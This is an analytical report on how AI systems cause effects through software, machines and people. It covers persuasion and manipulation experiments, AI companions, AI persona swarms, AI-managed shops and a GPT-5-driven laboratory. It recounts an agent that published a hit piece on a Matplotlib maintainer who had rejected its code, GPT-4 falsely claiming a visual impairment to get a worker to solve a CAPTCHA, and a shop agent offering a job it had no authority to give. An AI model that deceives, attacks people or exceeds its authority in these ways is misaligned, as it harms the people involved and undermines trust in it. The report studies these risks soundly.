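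Engineers can also make mistakes easier to undo. A database can mark records as deleted and keep them for thirty days, a payment system can hold a payment for an hour before sending it, and an agent can work on a copy of a website until someone approves the changes. These measures take storage and time, and keeping deleted records may conflict with privacy laws that require a company to erase them. Backups also have to be stored where the agent can't change or delete them, or the command that destroys the data may destroy them too.

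A company can use a backup to restore a table that an agent deleted, but it can't retrieve customer records that have reached a stranger's computer. An agent can cause such a leak with a tool that only reads data and any tool that sends messages, so read-only access may be more dangerous than it looks in a list of permissions.

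## Socio-cultural actuation: acting through people and groups

When an AI system acts through people, the result depends on what they come to believe or decide to do, which developers cannot determine in advance by setting permissions. A database server runs any valid command from an account with the right permissions, but a person who receives an e-mail may ignore it, misread it or ask a colleague whether it makes sense.

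The change can happen in one person or in a group. Suppose a chatbot convinces a man to skip his flu vaccination. An investigator could compare his earlier plans with what he did and read the conversation in between. Suppose instead that half a town comes to assume that nobody bothers with the vaccine any more. Many of these residents may never have used a chatbot, and correcting one of them achieves little while the neighbours still behave as before. The evidence about individuals is much stronger because researchers can randomly assign people to different conversations, whereas studying a norm in the same way would require assigning whole towns.

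### Informing, persuading, manipulating and deceiving

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the person can examine. Manipulation bypasses the person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias, and deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Informing someone differs from persuasion because it doesn't aim at a particular choice.

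Suppose a woman asks an energy company's chatbot whether to replace her gas boiler with a heat pump.

| Case | The chatbot's reply |
|---|---|
| Informing | Gives the price and running costs of both, including the figures that favour the boiler |
| Persuading | Openly recommends the heat pump and supports this with accurate savings that she can check |
| Manipulating | Dwells on true stories of carbon monoxide deaths, although her boiler has just passed an inspection |
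| Deceiving | Deliberately doubles the savings in the company's own data |

All four replies could lead to the same purchase, and the purchase could be a good one. The manipulative reply would also pass a fact-check, since every story in it is true. A more useful check is whether a reply would still persuade her if she knew how the company had told the model to write it. The open recommendation probably would, while the frightening stories would be much less persuasive.

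Deception is the hardest of these to apply to a language model because the definition requires intent. If the model makes up a savings figure by mistake, it misleads her just as badly, but the developer has a different fault to fix.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. In their view, telling her the carbon monoxide stories wrongs her even if she keeps the boiler. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

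### Influence that nobody intended

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it had made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI had not intended to reinforce mistaken beliefs. But if a user dropped a sensible plan because ChatGPT praised a foolish one, that was still socio-cultural actuation by the effector test, just as a robot arm that knocks over a glass while wiping a table has physically acted on the glass.

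An output counts as actuation only if it changes what a person believes or does. To judge this, an assessor has to ask what the person would have believed or done after a different reply, or after none. In most conversations the person would have believed and done much the same, so the concept is not too broad to be useful, even though almost everything a chatbot outputs has some effect on its reader. Harmless changes also count as actuation, but a risk assessment need not cover them.

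Intention still matters for prevention. A company can ban instructions that tell a model to push customers towards a product, but accidental influence involves no such instruction, and the company will discover it only if it measures what happens to its users.

### How far a conversation moves political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments. The researchers recruited 76,977 adults in the UK, and each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

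Across the conditions tested, the conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points on average. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained among GPT-4o's participants. A ten-point shift would have shrunk to about four points, which is still a lot for a conversation that averaged nine minutes.

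The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what made the difference.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Training a model with ten times as much computation | 1.59 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Having a second model pick the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.32 |
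| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence, compared with just "be persuasive" | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.43 |

Tailoring messages to each voter, shown in the last row, helped by less than half a point in these experiments. This is surprising because much of the public worry about AI persuasion concerns such tailoring. Models did best when they filled the conversation with claims, and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. Some techniques from political psychology, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, worked worse than simply instructing the model to be persuasive.

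Choosing among draft replies raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. A developer's safeguards on its largest models therefore can't prevent this kind of persuasion, because people can produce it with a small model they control.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that randomly assigned voters to talk with a model arguing for one of the two leading candidates. The experiments had 2,306 participants before the 2024 US presidential election, 1,530 before Canada's 2025 federal election and 2,118 before Poland's 2025 presidential election. In the US, the model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the model supporting Donald Trump moved likely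 Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the model's candidate moved about 10 points towards that candidate.

Lin and colleagues note that these effects are larger than researchers usually find for video adverts. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found. The small US figures are probably the better guide to a campaign in which voters have already heard a lot about both candidates. Opinions on obscure policies are easier to change, partly because people are less committed to them.

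A fair test of AI's persuasiveness compares it with skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts. The written format suits a system that can produce a paragraph of evidence in seconds, and a debater might have done better in person. But a campaign could run enough copies of a chatbot to talk with a million voters individually, which it couldn't do with expert debaters.

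### More claims, more of them false

Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model to check 466,769 claims that models made in the UK experiments, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were rated accurate, but the share was lower when the models were more persuasive. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figures in one experiment were 56% and 70%.

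The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. Participants in the most persuasive conditions therefore saw about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with 0.9 in an average conversation.

The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, an author of both election papers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The false claims probably appear because a model pushed to produce more evidence runs short of good evidence.

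If so, developers may be able to reduce the errors without making the model less persuasive. Training open-weight models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 points and left their persuasiveness about the same. A model that persuades people with true but one-sided evidence would be an improvement, although it could still mislead them.

AI models can also make more errors when arguing for one political side. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told every model to be truthful. Nature Asia (2025) quotes a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who attribute this to imbalances in what the models "know". The researchers intended the models to persuade people, but the difference in accuracy between the sides was an unintended influence.

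### Manipulation in politics, finance and health

Akbulut and colleagues measured the methods the AI used as well as the results, because changing someone's mind isn't manipulation in itself. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants talked with Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy, others about how to divide an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and others about two invented food supplements.

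The model always had a hidden goal, such as getting more money into the risky fund. In one condition, the researchers told it to use particular manipulative techniques. In the other, they specified no techniques and told it not to deceive. A control group read cards that were also one-sided, so the results show what the conversation added to biased reading material. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. The petitions and payments were fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end.

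Gemini's effect was strongest on financial choices, where both versions changed more minds than the cards did and led more people to stake money. In politics, both versions changed more minds and won more petition signatures than the cards, but had no clear effect on donations. Results on health were weak and mixed. The version with only a goal was less likely than the cards to strengthen the views of people who already leaned the model's way. Safety training on health topics may have made the model dull, since participants found it repetitive there, but the health cards were also unusually persuasive.

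In the political conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when the researchers asked for one, compared with 8.8% when they gave the model only a goal. Yet both versions changed about the same number of minds in these conversations. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while maligning other groups was associated with more.

These last results are only correlations. A model may appeal to fear because a participant has already resisted several arguments. The comparison between the two versions is stronger evidence because participants were randomly assigned to them. It suggests that counting manipulative sentences, which developers can easily do before a release, poorly predicts how many people a model will sway. Results from one country also don't transfer well to others. Of the 24 comparisons between India and the two Western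 countries, 22 showed a significant difference.

Akbulut and colleagues measured opinions immediately after the conversation, so they can't tell how long the changes last. The study also didn't cover companionship or romance, where a system may have months to gain a person's trust.

### AI companions and loneliness

Many people have already formed such relationships. A Gallup survey with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital found that 33% of people aged 15 to 22 had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* says that 27% of US adults who use the internet have significant social or emotional interactions with AI. A third of those, or about 9% of all adult internet users, consider the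 system a friend.

Gallup conducted 15,925 interviews in 16 countries between May and August 2026. Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) reports that in 14 of those countries Gallup surveyed people online without selecting them at random. The sample may therefore include too many people who spend much of their time online, so the 33% figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

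Young people who used AI as a companion had 70% higher odds of being highly lonely than other young people after Gallup adjusted for other factors, the Jordanian news site Khaberni (2026) reports. If 20% of the other young people were highly lonely, for example, that would mean about 30% of companion users were.

Companions might cause loneliness by taking up time that people would otherwise spend with friends. Lonely people might also seek out companions, and David Bickham, the Digital Wellness Lab's research director, says they do. Or something else might cause both loneliness and companion use. The following invented figures for 1,000 teenagers show how this could happen.

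| Group | Companion users | Highly lonely users | Non-users | Highly lonely non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed schools recently | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Did not change schools | 160 | 16 | 640 | 64 |
| Everyone | 260 | 66 (25%) | 740 | 114 (15%) |

Half of those who changed schools are highly lonely, as are 10% of those who didn't, whether or not they use a companion. Companions have no effect on anyone in this example, yet users' odds of being highly lonely are 87% higher than non-users' because changing schools makes both loneliness and companion use more common. Researchers can correct for a shared cause like this only if they asked about it.

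A trial that randomly assigned companions to some volunteers and not others would be more informative, though it would miss effects that take years to appear. For now, the survey supports the more modest conclusion that companion providers have many lonely users, and that lonely people may find it harder to leave or question a system they rely on for company.

### Conventions, vocabulary and artificial crowds

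Groups settle many questions by convention, such as which side of a corridor to walk on. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Science Advances), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied whether groups of language models do the same. They formed groups of 24 to 200 copies of a model and repeatedly paired the copies at random. Each copy in a pair chose a name from a list, and both gained points if the names matched or lost points if they didn't. Each copy had a record only of its own recent rounds, yet the groups settled on shared names. The groups also came to favour some names over others even when single copies had shown no preference, so testing one copy would not have revealed the group's bias. A small number of copies that always used a different name could sometimes get the rest to adopt it.

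The experiment shows that conventions can arise among models without anyone designing them. But it involved no people, and by the effector test it was software acting on software. It becomes relevant to socio-cultural actuation if people adopt the models' conventions, for instance because thousands of shopping agents all describe a product in the same terms.

There is some evidence that people pick up language from models. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura and colleagues analysed 360,445 academic talks on YouTube and 771,591 podcast episodes. After ChatGPT's release, speakers began to use words that it favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", more often than the earlier trend would predict. Some academics may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT had edited, but that is less likely in podcast conversations. The study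 was observational, so other causes are hard to exclude entirely, but the timing and the particular words make ChatGPT's influence the most plausible explanation.

Saying "delve" more often is harmless, but the finding matters because millions of people seem to have shifted slightly in the same direction without anyone intending it, and most of them probably didn't notice. It is an open question whether moral or political judgements can spread from models in the same way, and people may be more careful about their opinions than about their word choice.

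Deliberate influence on groups could be more dangerous. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article published in *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder and colleagues warn about large numbers of AI-controlled personas, each with a lasting identity and a memory. The personas would coordinate but vary their wording enough to look independent. Earlier networks of fake accounts were often easy to spot because they posted identical text.

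The personas could influence a debate without persuading anyone by argument. Suppose 40 residents discuss a new housing estate on a local forum, with 30 against it and 10 in favour. If 25 artificial residents join in support, the estate appears to have majority support, with 35 of 65 in favour. A real opponent may then keep quiet, and a councillor who reads the forum may misjudge local opinion, although none of the 40 has changed their mind. Schroeder and colleagues also expect such personas to fill the web with text that later models train on.

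Nobody has measured an AI swarm changing what a real community regards as normal, so this effect is still a prediction. Models can already keep up a persona, coordinate and hold persuasive conversations, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to converse with members of the public. Forum members might learn to discount anonymous accounts, which would weaken a swarm but also make it harder for real strangers to be heard. People might also slowly lose influence over their institutions without any malicious campaign, but this is more speculative still.

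### An agent's attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent tried to damage the reputation of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets people run personal AI agents. Using an account called crabby-rathbun, it had submitted a minor performance improvement for a task labelled "Good first issue", as Willison recounts. Shambaugh rejected the submission because contributions had to come from people, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The agent then researched Shambaugh, published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog attacking him, and linked to the post from the rejected submission.

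The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, part of Shambaugh's own series about the case on The Shamblog, reproduces the operator's statement. The operator had told the agent to fix bugs in scientific software, write a blog about its work and deal with comments by itself, with typical messages like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When complaints came in, the operator told the agent to "act more professional".

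A file describing the agent's personality included the label "scientific programming God" and instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down, but also not to be an asshole. There was no sign of the elaborate tricks people use to get past a model's safeguards.

Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator directed the attack at 20%, and that a human was pretending to be an AI at 5%. The agent was active for 59 hours without a long break and published long posts faster than a person could have researched them. But the operator is anonymous, had a motive to play down any involvement, and released no complete logs. The odds are the judgement of one well-informed person who was also the target of the attack.

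The agent published the post through programmatic tool use, but any damage to Shambaugh's reputation had to come from readers. The attack failed to pressure him into accepting the code, but it worked better on strangers. In an earlier post on The Shamblog, he estimates that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog. People who read his account or the whole discussion were less likely to side with the agent. Those comments aren't a representative sample, and some commenters may already have disliked the project's rule. But the comments fit a familiar pattern in which the first version of a story that people read has an advantage.

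The agent later published an apology, but the attack stayed online. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack. A harness that held every post as a draft until the operator approved it would have prevented the episode, provided the operator read the drafts.

### What makes people different from machines and software

The main protection against harm through this route is that people can refuse, as Shambaugh did. An AI system that pays someone to do physical work also needs that person to agree. But people can refuse only if they recognise that there is something to refuse, and even then this protection is unreliable. The participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and many still shifted their views. A label identifying a chatbot as an AI may therefore protect users less than regulators hope.

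The effects are often slow and hard to attribute. A conversation may change an opinion in nine minutes, but the voter acts on it weeks later, after seeing the news and arguing with relatives, and may not remember what tipped the balance. A chat log records what the model wrote without recording what the reader made of it. Researchers get around this by comparing large groups. To detect a difference $\delta$ between two groups reliably, a study needs roughly

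$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people in each group, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results vary. If changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, finding a two-point shift takes about 1,600 people per group, and finding a half-point shift takes about 25,600. Outside an experiment there is usually no comparison group at all, because nearly everyone has access to the same few chatbots.

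People's beliefs also can't be restored from a backup, as software can. When OpenAI returned to the previous version of ChatGPT in April 2025, that didn't undo any changes in what users believed. Corrections help, but psychologists have repeatedly found that people go on relying on a claim after learning that it was false. Akbulut and colleagues therefore ended their experiments with an explanatory video, a text and a compulsory quiz, a debriefing that users of ordinary chatbots don't get.

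### A two-point shift in a large electorate

A two-point shift in one person's opinion would hardly ever matter. A shift of that size across 100 million voters could matter a great deal if it made 2% of them switch from candidate A to candidate B. A would lose 2 million votes and B would gain 2 million, changing the margin by four percentage points. A 51% to 49% win for A would become a 51% to 49% win for B.

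The obvious objections are that most people will never have such a conversation, that the effects fade, and that the other side will campaign too. The table below adjusts for each, using invented but plausible numbers.

| Assumption | Voters who switch | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of all voters switch | 2,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Only 10% of voters have the conversation | 200,000 | 400,000 |
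| A third of the effect lasts until election day | 67,000 | 133,000 |
| Rival messages cancel three quarters of the rest | 17,000 | 33,000 |

The final figure is 0.03 percentage points, less than a hundredth of the first, and would be too small to matter in almost any national election. But in 2020 Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by about 43,000 votes in total, and without those states he would not have had an electoral college majority. An extra 33,000 votes spread evenly over the country would not have changed that result, but a campaign that concentrated its conversations in a few close states might have come near to changing it.

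The calculation also assumes that a two-point shift in opinion moves 2% of votes, which is probably too high. On a 0-to-100 scale, a two-point shift changes the preferred candidate only for people within two points of the middle. If opinions were spread evenly, that would be 2% of voters. In a polarised country, perhaps 5% of voters lie between 40 and 60. If those voters are spread evenly across that range, 0.5% of all voters would cross the middle, and every number in the table would be a quarter as large.

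Of the three objections, the one about exposure is the strongest against deliberate campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues raise it themselves, noting that they paid their participants and that it is unclear how many people would otherwise choose to discuss policy with a chatbot at length. Participants continued for an average of seven turns when only two were required for payment, which suggests the conversations held their interest, but doesn't show that they would have started one without being paid. The objection is weaker for general-purpose chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people already consult each week, sometimes about politics. But most of those conversations aren't attempts to persuade, so each is likely to have a much smaller effect than those in the experiments.

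Fading matters less if a campaign talks to people the day before the vote, because the effect only needs to last a day. Repeated conversations might also renew the effect, but the experiments didn't test months of regular use.

Rival messages cancel out only to the extent that both sides reach similar voters with similarly persuasive systems. In the US experiment, the model supporting Harris moved opposing voters more than twice as far as the model supporting Trump, so equal numbers of conversations would not have cancelled out. Opponents also have to know about a campaign to counter it. If an accident of training made a popular chatbot lean slightly in favour of rent control, its developer might not know, and tenants and landlords who asked it for advice would have no reason to suspect it. Someone would first have to compare its answers with those of other models, and then recruit thousands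 of people to find out whether the difference had changed anyone's mind.

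## Actions that combine machines, software and people

Many actions, like the attack on Scott Shambaugh, combine effectors. The effector test is easy to apply to each step of e-mailing an invoice, but harder to apply in some other cases.

### Four hard cases

| Action | What changes | Effector | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent e-mails a technician, who turns a valve | A message arrives | Mail server | Programmatic tool use |
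| | The valve closes | Technician | Socio-cultural actuation |
| An agent writes code that flies a drone | The drone's stored flight program changes | Software | Programmatic tool use |
| | The drone moves | Motors and rotors | Physical actuation |
| An agent pays a stranger to deliver a parcel | Money leaves an account | Payment software | Programmatic tool use |
| | The parcel crosses town | Stranger | Socio-cultural actuation |
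| A trading agent sells shares | The shares change hands | Exchange's software | Programmatic tool use |
| | Other traders sell and the price falls further | People and programs | Mixed |

In the first case, the last step is socio-cultural actuation even if closing the valve floods a basement, because a route describes the effector rather than the damage. An assessor who looked for floods and injuries only under physical actuation would miss any that people cause by hand when they follow a system's advice.

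The classification changes if the valve has an electric motor and the technician presses a button, because a machine now closes the valve and the last step is physical actuation. This change seems artificial, since the e-mail, the technician's decision and the flooded basement are all the same. The motor does make a practical difference, because an engineer can fit an interlock that cuts its power while the pumps are running, whereas a hand-turned valve needs a padlock. But the decision to press the button needs a separate entry, because an assessor who recorded only the motor would leave out the technician, who could have phoned to check that the e-mail was genuine.

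A reasonable rule for dividing an action into steps is to list a step separately if somebody could check or stop the action there, or if its result lasts without the system. If a model steers the drone by sending commands several times a second, the software in between only relays them, and the flight is a single physical step. If the model writes a program that the drone stores and runs for twenty minutes, the program is a separate step, because a supervisor can read it before take-off and it keeps working after someone switches the model off. An electric bicycle doesn't need its own line if the stranger uses one to deliver the parcel, although its motor helps to move the parcel.

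Trading is the hardest case to classify. Suppose an agent's sale pushes a share price down by 0.3%. Trading programs react and take the fall to 1.5%, then fund managers notice and sell too, until the price is down 4%. The later fall has thousands of effectors, and some orders come from people approving what a program suggested. Nobody outside the exchange could classify every order, and the resulting list would be useless. Steps can't be classified by route here, because no step is both small enough to have one effector and large enough to matter. It makes more sense to call the whole reaction mixed and look for safeguards that stop both people and programs, such as a trading halt.

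In the other three cases, a single label for the whole action would be worse. A label based on the first step would nearly always be "programmatic tool use". A label based on the last step would draw attention to the drone's rotors rather than the flight program, which is much easier to correct.

### A laboratory run with GPT-5

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected a language model to laboratory machines. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* how GPT-5 searched for a cheaper way to make a fluorescent test protein. The method, cell-free protein synthesis, uses a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals instead of living cells.

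GPT-5 wrote a file describing a plastic plate with 384 small wells. The plate held 78 mixtures, with four copies of each, plus controls. A program checked that the layout was correct, the reagents were in stock and the volumes were allowed. Ginkgo's software then converted the design into instructions for robotic arms and liquid dispensers. The machines mixed and incubated the samples and measured how brightly they glowed. GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch.

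Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates. Smith and colleagues also report totals of more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures, which presumably include further tests. The cheapest mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and yielded 27% more protein per litre.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) presents this as a way around the slow repetition of experiments that holds back much of biology. The speed is impressive, but it's hard to tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the machine protocols and adjusted the stock solutions so the dispensers worked accurately. Before the fourth round, when costs fell sharply, the staff also improved the cell extract and DNA, and GPT-5 received internet access, data-analysis software and the paper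 describing the previous record. The $698 figure came from that earlier paper, not from a side-by-side test.

Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one, GPT-5 overrode a fixed volume and made the reactions too large. In the other, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in the wells. Both designs had passed the check, and the machines carried them out. The error rate was low partly because the check had already rejected other designs, which is why the researchers requested twice as many as they needed.

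A wasted plate was about the worst likely result, because GPT-5 could only choose amounts of listed reagents for tiny reactions that made a harmless protein. The check established only that the laboratory could run a design, so a laboratory that accepted designs for any product would need a separate check that the product was safe.

### Shops with an AI manager

In Project Vend, Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to its instructions, Claude could e-mail people to request physical tasks for an hourly fee. Anthropic concluded that Claude made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully. Newer models did better in a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, and weeks with losses became rare. These models had no access to a payment system, so they had to ask a person before buying anything. People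 also still delivered the goods and filled the shelves.

The agent had no payment access, but it could still make unauthorised commitments by sending messages. When an employee reported shoplifting, the agent tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. It backed down only after a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone.

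Andon Labs later gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop in San Francisco and make a profit. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that in April, Luna handled hiring, stock and prices, while attendants greeted customers and restocked shelves. Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay. At a café run the same way, Fortune (2026) reports, the lead agent advertised for a barista, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers.

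In August, Luna, an AI store manager, recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026), Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and lost track of it. Before the recommendation, Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Andon Labs staff then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The company announced this as the first case it knew of in which an AI boss had fired a person, but cautioned that it was "a single event" (The Star, *A real-life Terminator*, 2026).

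People prompted the decision, approved it and ended the contract, so "AI fires worker" is a poor description of what happened. Their review was a weak check on Luna because the reviewers worked for the company that had raised the question.

The shop has yet to make a profit. Its bank balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* (2026). Some of the mistakes in these experiments happen because the AI manager doesn't know its physical surroundings. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of an agent called Mona, which ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. The software processed the order without difficulty, and only the staff noticed the problem. When they objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably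 explode.

### Hiring strangers

Safety tests of GPT-4 in 2023 produced an early case of an AI system using a hired worker. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had the model try to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, asking for help. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a visual impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. OpenAI published the exchange in its documentation for GPT-4. Researchers prompted the model and operated the browser for it, so it was less independent than many retellings suggest.

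AI agents can hire people through RentAHuman, a marketplace built for that purpose and launched in February 2026. It accepts job postings through its website, an API and the Model Context Protocol. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 job postings publicly visible on 20 February, of which 99 had come through the API or the Model Context Protocol. The number posted by AI agents is unknown, because a person could have written some of those 99 and a program controlling a browser could have submitted some of the others.

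The median pay was $25 per worker. Some postings sought fraudulent accounts, false identities or paid activity on social media. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 postings with one false alarm. But they had written the rules after labelling the same postings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. Workers couldn't tell who was hiring them, because the marketplace labelled 300 of the posters "human", including all 99 that used the channels for programs.

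The marketplace's postings drew 50,953 applications, but people filled only about 295 of the 12,049 places on offer. Mehta and Deshkumar describe the 295 as postings in one passage, but their other counts show that this can't be right. Requesters had marked 37 postings as completed, but 35 of those showed no places filled. The company has since reported on its page at the startup investor Y Combinator that it is running live projects, including an AI-managed laundromat, but the page is promotional and gives little detail.

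Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that a software agent can gain a person's physical abilities and senses by hiring someone, so it doesn't need robots. The agent can also divide a crime into errands that each look innocent. Someone who delivers a sealed parcel may not know what it is for, and so may have no reason to refuse. Krook doubts that existing law would hold anyone responsible if the worker didn't know about the crime, the user hadn't asked for it and the agent had no legal personhood. He proposes strict liability, which requires no proof of intent, for users and workers who take commonly known risks. That would give users a reason to supervise their agents, but it seems harsh on a courier who had no practical way to find out who the employer was.

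### Human hands in a real laboratory

People who agree to do a job may still be unable to do it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together model how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

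Four people with AI help (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). On one core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the procedures even when they didn't finish.

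The models often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and reagents, and novices may lack the knowledge to notice these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Some laboratory skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are probably easier to learn from a video than from text.

Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They estimate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the models appeared to multiply the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect from those models, but it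 doesn't show that they had no effect.

The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available partway through. Better models could correct the wrong sequences without improving anyone's manual skill, and the trial doesn't show which limit would matter more today. The researchers also provided an equipped laboratory and most of the materials, which a novice outside the trial would have to obtain. But a system that can hire people could choose an experienced technician instead of a novice.

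### Using one kind of access to get another

The TaskRabbit worker's physical action was trivial, but solving the puzzle could let a program into a website that was meant to exclude it. Some postings in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample sought similar help, such as impersonating someone or supplying a login code. In these cases, a person's action expands what software can do. Software can also expand access to people's actions, as when a connection to a hiring marketplace lets an agent reach thousands of people through one new tool.

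Stix and colleagues recommend three checks before anyone gives a system a new affordance. The people responsible should first ask whether the task requires it. They should then consider every action it could enable, with the possible consequences, and use permissions to restrict it as far as feasible. Finally, they should allow for the possibility that future, highly advanced systems will manipulate poorly informed users into granting more affordances or permissions.

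A system might gain access without manipulating anyone. Suppose a shop's agent can read customer records but not change them, and it truthfully reports that it could correct fifty addresses in a minute if it had write access. A busy employee may well grant it, and the agent can then change every other record too. The persuasion experiments suggest that warning employees may not be enough. It is safer to have someone who doesn't work with the agent decide on such requests, and to make the extra access expire when the task is done.

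The advice to consider every action is sound for a tool that does one thing, but nobody can follow it literally for a hiring marketplace, because a hired person can do almost anything. It would be more practical to set a spending limit, allow only certain kinds of job and have an employee read each posting before it goes out.

### Multiplying the steps

An extra effector can also make a harm more likely. Assessors look for such effects when they examine pairs of aspects. A simple calculation with invented probabilities illustrates how large the effects can be.

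Suppose an agent at a waterworks can cause a flood only if it sends a wrong instruction to close a valve, the control software carries out the instruction, and nobody reopens the valve in time. If each step has a probability of 0.5, given the steps before it, the probability of a flood is

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.125$$

Now suppose the agent can also e-mail a technician, who has a 0.4 chance of closing the valve by hand, whether or not the software would have done it. The middle step fails only if both ways fail, so the probability becomes

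$$0.5 \times \left[1 - (1-0.5)(1-0.4)\right] \times 0.5 = 0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.175$$

The technician is less likely than the software to carry out the instruction, yet adding the technician makes a flood 40% more likely. Repetition has a larger effect. Ten independent tries through the software alone give

$$1 - (1-0.125)^{10} \approx 0.74$$
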